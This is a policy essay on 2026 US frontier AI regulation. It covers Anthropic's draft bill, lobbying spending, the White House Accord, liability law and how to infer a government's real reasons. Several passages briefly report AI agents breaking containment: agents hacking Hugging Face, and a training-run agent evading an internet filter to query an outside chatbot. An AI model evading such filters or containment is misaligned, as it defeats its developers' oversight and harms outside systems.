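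The duties would bind Anthropic, but many of them describe what it already does. In June 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic already published its safety policies and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar ones. He wanted a law because the companies' incentives might change as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The draft goes further in one important way, by letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it. Any company could face such an order, especially one whose own agents have got out of control.

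However, only the Commerce Department could ask for the order, and a federal judge in Washington would have to agree. The draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this restriction, because the government forced it to suspend its best models in June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, says the bill wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers, which would include the power the government used in June. The ban on other agencies suspending models seems to contradict this, so Congress would need to clarify the wording.

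Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, offers a more sympathetic explanation. He notes that even someone who cares about safety might limit the shutdown power if they didn't trust the president not to abuse it against a company he disliked. This concern is reasonable, though it also serves the companies' own interests.

The bill does worst on stricter law. It would override state rules on outside audits, and on risk disclosure and incident reporting, the main subjects of California's SB 53. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025. In its June framework, Anthropic said that Congress should preempt state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The bill is stronger than SB 53 in some respects, because it includes mandatory audits and a power to halt a model, which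 SB 53 lacks. But it would stop states from adding their own audits later, and Bullock thinks it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the rival bill in the House. He cites its emergency powers and the agency's very limited ability to write new rules.

Other supporters of regulation are harsher. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author, called the bill "astonishingly bad". The blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic is more afraid of enforcement against itself than of weak enforcement against everyone (*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Thezvi's follow-up, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, gives Cimino's answers, with objections. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken its damage threshold from California law and would revise the draft to give states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators. He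 also pointed out that the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems. It would therefore have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in, but proof of a much larger danger before the model could be halted.

Auditors are the other weak point. Developers could pay their evaluators directly as long as the pay didn't depend on the result, which Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls a conflict of interest. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this limit on pay is too weak a safeguard. Factories there used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, describes how some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who got a fixed fee from a central fund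 and faced spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Even without a bonus for a favorable report, the ordinary auditors had reason to be lenient if they wanted the factory to hire them again.

Anthropic knows about this problem, and its June framework suggests pooled funding for evaluators, official ratings and random assignment in high-stakes cases. Cimino says the company is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most lenient reviewer. Bullock does credit the draft with giving auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would.

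Together, the tests count against the version of the capture argument that Sacks and Ferguson use, because the bill would do little to keep newcomers out. Its flaws mostly protect large developers from states, regulators and demanding auditors. The more plausible charge is therefore corrosive capture, which a stricter bill would remedy. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early private draft, so these provisions may change.

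### OpenAI's call for national rules

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators for an agency that would license the most capable models, and said the rules should spare smaller companies. That proposal appears to protect small firms, but a licence could still delay a newcomer about to reach the frontier. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

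In March 2025, OpenAI had also asked the White House to preempt state AI laws and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. That plan clearly fails the test about stricter law, and OpenAI could have left the partnership. Mandatory rules are a real improvement. Whether the new call is an attempt at regulatory capture depends mostly on what it would do to state laws and on whether the government or OpenAI would choose the auditors.

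### The same tests for the opponents

The companies that oppose regulation have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large developer, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the risks of AI overblown. He may well believe this, but he would have a reason to say it even if he didn't, so his reassurance deserves as much skepticism as Amodei's warnings. Sacks is an investor as well as an adviser. In 2025, The New York Times counted at least 449 holdings in companies with ties to AI in his financial disclosures. He denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers.

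SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already exempt almost all start-ups, so blocking these laws mainly relieves the largest developers, even though opponents often say they are defending start-ups. Start-ups and their investors have a better case against broader state laws on ordinary uses of AI.

Preemption without a federal safety duty fails the other tests more clearly than Anthropic's bill does. It removes stricter laws and requires nothing of the companies that ask for it. The White House Accord promises outside auditors, but it sets no penalty for a company that picks a friendly one.

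Fear of capture is also an argument against preemption. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout criticises AI companies for seeking a special regulator, an antitrust exemption and freedom from state law. She concludes that governments should strengthen existing law and let many people enforce it, including state attorneys general and private citizens, so that capturing Washington isn't enough. If there is a single national regulator, an industry has to win only once. Sacks and Ferguson share her suspicion of the companies, but that suspicion supports her conclusion better than it supports letting the companies police themselves.

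### What each side spends

Both sides spend heavily on elections and lobbying. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants one light national framework in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman and his wife personally gave the committee $25 million in 2025, a donation that is in tension with OpenAI's call for mandatory rules.

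Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. In an essay on AI policy, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals.

| Spender | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million announced for 2025 | Elections, against state AI laws |
| Meta | $65 million, later cut to $40 million | Elections, against AI regulation |
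| Anthropic | $20 million announced in February 2026 | Elections, for AI safety rules |
| Meta | about $26 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Nvidia | about $5 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Anthropic | about $3 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| OpenAI | about $3 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |

On these election figures, opponents outspent Anthropic by about eight to one, but the comparison is rough because it leaves out Public First Action's other donors, and a committee's announced total can include money it hasn't yet received or spent. Jay Shooster, a commentator quoted by thezvi, says groups opposing regulation are spending far less than they advertised. Meta's withdrawal of $25 million during the campaign is consistent with his claim.

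The lobbying figures are even harder to divide into spending for and against AI safety rules, because they cover other issues too. Meta also lobbies about privacy and children's safety, and Nvidia about export controls. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), but not all of its lobbying is about safety. In California, it spent at least $90,000 over the past year promoting data centre construction.

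## The case for mandatory requirements, and the reply that voluntary action and existing law suffice

The case for mandatory safety rules does not depend on whether AI executives are sincere about safety. Its best-known early statement is *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers published in *Science* in May 2024. They warned that without regulation, companies might cut corners on safety to gain an edge over rivals. They wanted governments to register the most capable models, require developers to show before release that the risks were acceptable, and prepare rules that would take effect automatically once AI reached certain abilities. They also wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable future systems.

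Congress has passed none of these measures. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, American states have a political opening and a "moral duty" to protect their citizens.

Supporters of mandatory rules make four arguments. First, developers would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Second, each developer fears falling behind its competitors if it slows down alone. Third, outsiders can't check whether developers keep their promises. Fourth, lawsuits don't work when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, or when no one survives to sue.

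### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost that one party imposes on others an externality. A draft of the Science article compared AI developers to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to save money.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. It prevents an expected loss of $100 million, so it is worth buying. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected saving is only $10 million. If it considers only its own money, it will skip the precaution. (These figures are invented.)

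AI executives would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason to be careful that factory owners who pollute a river from upstream don't have. But an executive's own death would be only a small part of the harm, since about eight billion other people would die too.

A better objection is that developers don't receive the full benefit of AI either. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2% of the value of their inventions, while most of the rest went to consumers. A company deciding whether to delay a release for testing therefore ignores most of what its customers would lose by waiting, just as it ignores most of the danger to them. The externality argument is strongest for precautions that don't delay a release, such as securing a model's files or monitoring agents during training. For tests that do, someone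 has to weigh the lost benefits against the danger, and the developer's profits are a poor measure of either.

### The cost of slowing down alone

A company may want to take a precaution but be afraid to do so alone. Exame's *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026), a Brazilian column, applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies. A company that slows down while its rivals speed up loses customers, staff and investment, perhaps permanently, so they all speed up no matter how much their executives believe in the danger. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders also say the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in a passage of *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* reprinted by the think tank CNAS (2024), warn that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken the others' incentives to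 behave responsibly.

A developer that stops alone does little to reduce the risk. If five developers each create a fifth of the risk, one that stops removes at most 20% of it, and less if its customers and researchers move to the other four. A law that requires the same precaution from all five reduces the risk from each, and none of them loses customers to the others by obeying. A national law can't bind foreign rivals that sell elsewhere, but most leading developers are American.

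The column probably overstates the problem by treating acceleration as the best choice regardless of what the others do. Banks and hospitals want suppliers they can trust, and a reputation for caution sometimes wins customers.

### Promises that outsiders can't check

Companies willing to hold back together would need to know that the others were really doing so. According to the Exame column, only the laboratories know what their models can do, and even they know only in part. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in until after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

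A government also needs to know which models exist before it can enforce any rule about them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) therefore discusses registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents as infrastructure for other rules. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate, and more visibility into models companies use internally.

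Companies can solve part of this problem themselves. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents in July, and their findings were embarrassing. But OpenAI chose the investigators and could have kept them out, and a legal duty matters most for a company that would refuse to be investigated.

### When nobody can pay

If courts could make developers pay for all the harm they caused, developers would have good reason to take every precaution worth its cost, and officials wouldn't need to tell them which ones. American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, falls far short of making them pay in full.

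In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil describes two gaps in existing tort law. Victims generally have to prove negligence, which is hard when nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in training a frontier model. Courts also have very limited power to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim.

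Even victims who win can't collect more than the company has, and after an extinction nobody could sue it at all.

Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risk when they cause smaller accidents. Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The threat of bankruptcy makes the developer account for only $10 million of that, leaving $90 million. If the same carelessness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident, a court could make up the difference by adding $900 million in punitive damages when one happens.

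Weil's method is elegant, but it requires a judge or jury to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't occurred, and experts disagree enormously about that probability. It also conflicts with current American law. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If the minor accident did $10 million of harm, Weil's method would require punitive damages of 90 times the compensation.

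Van der Merwe and his co-authors doubt that tort law can adequately handle very large harms. In a reply published by LawAI, Weil argues that taxing companies for the risks they create would be difficult, but that courts could often trace actual harm to a particular system and its developer. Tracing harm this way is plausible for an accident that leaves survivors and evidence.

Other proposals close only some of these gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would impose strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence, but a developer still couldn't cover the kind of harm that the bill's summary says no "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI companies collectively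 liable for catastrophic damages, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. Five companies worth $1 trillion each could cover half of the hypothetical loss. American nuclear operators already share the cost of a large accident in roughly this way.

### The reply that a worried company can just stop

When Amodei asked for a slowdown in September 2026, David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own. A week later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said much the same on Fox News. According to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story, he said a company that truly believes it is developing unsafe technology can just stop and doesn't need anyone to force it. He added that the government had enough tools for such problems and had used them before.

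This reply has some force. No law requires a company to train a dangerous model, and a company can stop today, whereas Congress may take years to act. Amodei in particular should at least explain why his company is still building more capable models. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expressed the fear that swarms of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

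Amodei applied the collective-action argument to his own company, explaining that Anthropic isn't the only one building frontier AI systems. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he wrote that the most effective step would be to regulate all American frontier developers, requiring transparency, outside audits and evaluators permanently embedded in each company. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI said it would do the same. But Amodei wanted the slowdown itself to be coordinated.

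Kratsios's reply also covers only a developer that knows its model is dangerous. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents in July, so it saw no reason to stop. A safety law is largely for careless or mistaken companies, and telling such a company to stop if it is worried won't help.

Companies paused or delayed work several times in 2026, which is the best evidence for Sacks and Kratsios's position. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay when he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. In late September OpenAI said it would pause training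 and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

So a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without collapsing, and the collective-action argument is wrong if it implies otherwise. But most of these pauses followed incidents, and each company decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Whatever fixes OpenAI made during the August pause did not prevent this, and no outsider had the authority to check them before training resumed.

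Anthropic's safety policy is harder to reconcile with Kratsios's position. The policy included a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As the collective-action argument predicts, one of the companies most worried about the danger decided that it would not stop alone in a close race, though it may also have wanted the revenue.

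California's SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks by then, but it didn't prevent the change because it lets developers rewrite their safety frameworks as long as they publish the new version and explain why. A stronger law would have to set a minimum that developers couldn't remove.

### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing of their models and protection against theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, broke each commitment into specific actions and scored companies on those they had publicly shown they were taking. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was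 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may protect its models well but say little about how, because a detailed description would help thieves. But the public can't tell a company that keeps quiet for security reasons from one that has done nothing, which is the problem behind the verification argument.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, had a panel of outside experts grade eight developers' general safety practices for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The panel used published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received grades in the D range. The experts graded companies against their own idea of good practice, not against what each company had promised,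 so the index is better evidence of how much companies differ than of how often they break their promises.

Some broken promises are easier to verify. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, xAI and other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, said it would finish within three months, and missed that deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later.

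Voluntary commitments still led several companies to write safety frameworks and pay for outside tests years before any American law required them to. A binding rule would have its largest effect on the companies that did the least voluntarily.

### The White House Accord

The administration's alternative to legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers of control:

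1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

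This design is sensible because banks already use a similar one and it doesn't require officials to prescribe technical safeguards that might be obsolete within a year. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

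But the companies haven't firmly promised to do any of it. In the accord, they say they "believe each company should implement" the four layers, and they use "will" only about meeting regularly to establish standards. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* quotes the assessment of a former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for national security risks. According to the negotiator, CFIUS agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and any government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from one.

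The wording would also make it harder for the FTC to accuse a company of deception for skipping the audit, because a company that says only that it believes in audits hasn't promised one.

Another gap in the accord is that it doesn't name the auditors, specify what they must test, or require companies to publish the findings, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The 2023 commitments were more detailed, and companies could show compliance with only about half of them.

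The board committee may matter more than critics expect, because directors who ignore clear warnings can face lawsuits from shareholders. In 2021 a Delaware court let such a case proceed against Boeing's directors over the crashes of the 737 MAX, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. A director who had received an alarming audit report would find it hard to claim ignorance. But such lawsuits compensate the company, not the public, and usually come after the damage.

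According to Nautilus, the accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. So even Trump and the six companies don't claim that voluntary action will always be enough.

### Whether existing law is enough

The other part of the official reply is that AI companies already have to obey the law. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, points out that product liability covers dangerous and defective goods, that negligence law covers careless companies, and that prosecutors can use criminal law in the worst cases. Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have also come to support holding AI companies liable, according to a Japanese report from Toyo Keizai, *深刻さを増すハッキング…AIの暴走で急浮上するオープンAIやアンソロピックの"法的責任"*.

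They agree that existing law applies but disagree that it is enough. Khan also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

The FTC's investigation of several leading AI companies will be the main test of existing law. The agency is examining potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents, which would give the government information that the accord doesn't. A White House task force, with the FTC's chairman as a vice chair, is also considering how far existing liability laws can reach.

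A practice is unfair under the FTC's statute if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh the injury. Because "likely" is enough, the FTC doesn't have to wait for a disaster. However, it usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order about privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. FTC orders on data security have often required companies to undergo outside assessments for 20 years, so the investigation could eventually produce something close to a mandatory audit. But that requirement would bind only the companies the FTC had pursued, and Facebook's example suggests that serious penalties could take years.

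Computer-crime law fits the summer's incidents badly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally break into computers. Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face. Senators from both parties have asked for new civil and criminal liability (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Crowell & Moring lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. The bills' sponsors evidently don't think current law clearly covers such hacking.

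Product liability is more promising. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* notes that lawsuits forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to change how they did business. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Judges have let several proceed past the first stage but have hardly begun to decide who is liable when an AI agent goes out of control.

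The constitutional protection of speech may limit these cases. FIRE, a free-expression group, describes two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide that wrongly identified a mushroom as safe. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable because the threat of lawsuits could deter people from sharing ideas. A chatbot's bad medical advice resembles the mushroom guide, while an agent that breaks into a computer does not. A model that explained how to spread a disease, one of the dangers that worry governments most, would be somewhere between the two.

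These laws work mainly after someone has been hurt. Kang (2026), in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, asks whether anyone could sue to prevent a catastrophe. Such a suit would be difficult in federal court, where plaintiffs must show an actual or imminent injury of their own, and judges rarely accept a fear that everyone shares as such an injury.

Kratsios is right that the government has other tools, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release, and informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart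 compare the use of laws for unintended purposes to patching old software, which makes every later change more expensive.

The June episode also weakens the administration's position. Its officials tell companies that nobody needs to force them to stop, but the administration has already forced one company to suspend two models. A company that fears arbitrary government action should prefer a law that specifies when officials may halt a model and lets a court review the decision.

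### The binding rules compared

A fine for skipping a precaution can work where damages for a catastrophe can't, because a regulator can impose it before anyone is hurt. In the earlier example, the precaution costs the developer $50 million and saves it $10 million, for a net cost of $40 million. If the law requires the precaution and the fine is $600 million, the EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in sales, complying is cheaper for the developer as long as its chance of being caught is above 1 in 15. If the fine is $1 million, breaking the law is cheaper even if the developer is certain to be caught.

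The table shows the accord beside two laws and a bill.

| Measure | Main duties | Outside checks | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None that are enforceable | Auditors the company chooses | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports | State officials | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports | External testers and the AI Office | Yes, within the EU market |
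| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Safety assessments, incident reports | Independent auditors | Yes, in an emergency |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill originally required "appropriate" safeguards too, according to an essay in Lawfare, but the final law concentrates on disclosure. This answers the objection about cost, because disclosure is inexpensive, and the objection that the danger is unproven, because incident reports provide evidence about it. The law does much less about the race between companies, because a developer can still write a weak safety plan. The Lawfare essay accepts that critics of such bills have found real flaws, but argues that the bills are much better than the average AI bill. If they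 fail, legislatures will probably pass something worse or nothing.

The EU's rules do more about incentives and verification. They require developers to reduce serious risks, back that requirement with large fines, and let the Commission evaluate models itself. They also bind foreign sellers, which answers the objection that European developers would lose their home market. Their incident reporting is weaker than it looks. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of code, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it's unclear which incidents the duty covers. It recommends that officials interpret the duty in light of its purpose and give companies stronger incentives to report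 voluntarily. Companies can underreport under a law too, but the EU can at least clarify the duty and then punish those that don't report.

The FRONTIER Act would go furthest in the United States. As introduced in June, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use is important because the EU's power over market access does not extend to it. The Secretary would have to find a specific, imminent danger before acting, which partly addresses the objection that fears of AI are exaggerated. But this requirement could make the power useless in an emergency that develops faster than officials can learn about it.

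In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was revising it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would require more incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would also override only less strict state laws. That addresses the suspicion that the industry wants a weak federal law to replace strong state ones. But the bill would lose much of its answer to the objection about a patchwork of state laws, because companies would still have to follow any stricter state rule.

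Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever they pass. A version that keeps Obernolte's support would have a better chance of becoming law.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, as a compromise between self-regulation and a new agency. Most brokers have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. A similar body for AI could hire people who understand the technology and change its rules quickly. Speed matters because models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Such a body would answer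 the objection that statutes go out of date, but it would worsen the worry about regulatory capture, since the industry would help to run its own regulator.

Officials who say they don't understand AI well enough to regulate it could still adopt strict liability, because it requires no technical standards. Strict liability is also hard to oppose on the grounds that the danger is imaginary, since a company would pay only for harm that its systems actually caused. If catastrophes never happen, a law limited to catastrophic harm should cost the company little beyond insurance and legal advice, and insurers would charge high premiums only if they thought the danger was real. Someone who calls the danger a hoax therefore has little reason to expect such a law to ruin the industry.

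## How to tell which reason a government is acting on

A stated reason is one officials give in public for a policy. A reason is operative if the policy would change without it. The two are often the same, but when they differ, critics can waste a lot of effort answering the stated one. For example, a legislator who halves the cost of a bill won't win over a president who talks about cost but really objects to states writing AI laws at all.

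Nobody can observe an operative reason directly, but each possible reason predicts different behaviour.

A government that opposes rules because of their cost should accept cheap duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents, and should suggest amendments that make an expensive bill cheaper. It should also soften when the companies that would pay for the rules ask for them, since they know the costs better than officials do. (A government that suspects those companies of trying to burden smaller rivals can discount the request, but then it should accept a version that exempts the rivals.)

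A government that doesn't believe in the danger should be unwilling to make sacrifices to reduce it, because it expects no benefit. If the disbelief is sincere, it should weaken when good evidence of the danger arrives. A government that repeats the same denial whatever happens is probably acting for another reason.

Officials may have at least four other reasons for opposing a rule. They may be doing what their donors want. They may oppose the rule because the other party proposed it. They may expect any regulator to abuse its powers. Or they may object on grounds of sovereignty, because a foreign body or, in a federal country, a state is making the rule.

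| Operative reason | What the government should accept | What should change its position |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap duties | A cheaper bill, or companies asking for rules |
| Disbelief | Duties that serve some other purpose | Evidence of danger |
| Donors | Whatever the donors accept | Donors changing their minds |
| Party identity | The same rule from its own side | Its own leaders adopting the idea |
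| Distrust of regulators | Rules that give officials little discretion | Tighter limits on the agency |
| Sovereignty | Rules it makes and controls itself | Control over the rule |

The Trump administration's conduct in 2026 offers four cases in which these predictions come apart.

### The letter to Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed HB 286, a frontier AI bill, for the 2026 session. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, much as California's SB 53 does. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those running a popular chatbot that minors were likely to use would also have had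 to publish a child protection plan. On 27 January a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recommended the bill with no votes against.

In February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's legislators a memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The one-page memo gave no legal justification, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The House's Republican majority leader then had the bill set aside, and it never got a final vote. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) notes that the bill had already stalled at the start of the month, so the memo may only have ended its remaining chances.

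The word "unfixable" fits badly with an objection about cost, because legislators can nearly always make a bill cheaper by raising a threshold or dropping a duty. The White House didn't ask them to. The bill was also cheap to comply with. The companies it covered already had to write a safety plan for California, and most AI companies had already promised to write such plans, according to Fiefia's press release in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

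A defender of the White House could argue that Utah's law would set a bad precedent. Even if that law was harmless, the next 20 state laws might not be, and the only way to prevent a patchwork is to oppose every such law. This is a real argument about cost, but it would no longer apply if Congress imposed the same duties on the whole country. The White House's response to a federal bill is therefore a better test of whether it is acting on this argument than the letter is.

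Doubt about catastrophic risk only partly explains the letter. Someone who thinks catastrophe is imaginary would see no benefit in a safety plan, but much of Utah's HB 286 was about chatbots and children, where belief in the harm doesn't depend on a forecast. Trump's order against state AI laws, Executive Order 14365, had exempted child safety from its proposed preemption. Mondaq's *White House AI Policy Update* points out that the administration opposed the Utah bill anyway.

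The bill's sponsor in the state Senate said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when reporters asked. KUER also reports that Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told NPR that David Sacks, who shaped the policy, was being inconsistent if national security was his real motive, because Sacks had also pushed to let Nvidia sell more chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Sacks has argued that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Still, it is hard to see how publishing a safety plan on a company's website could endanger the country more than selling the chips would.

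Party identity is a worse explanation, since Republicans wrote the bill and controlled the legislature. Sovereignty fits best, because the memo's objection was that the bill "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", which has been to keep states from writing their own AI laws.

### The order that Trump cancelled in May and signed in June

Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony at the last moment. The order would have set up a voluntary scheme in which developers gave the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he didn't want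 a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

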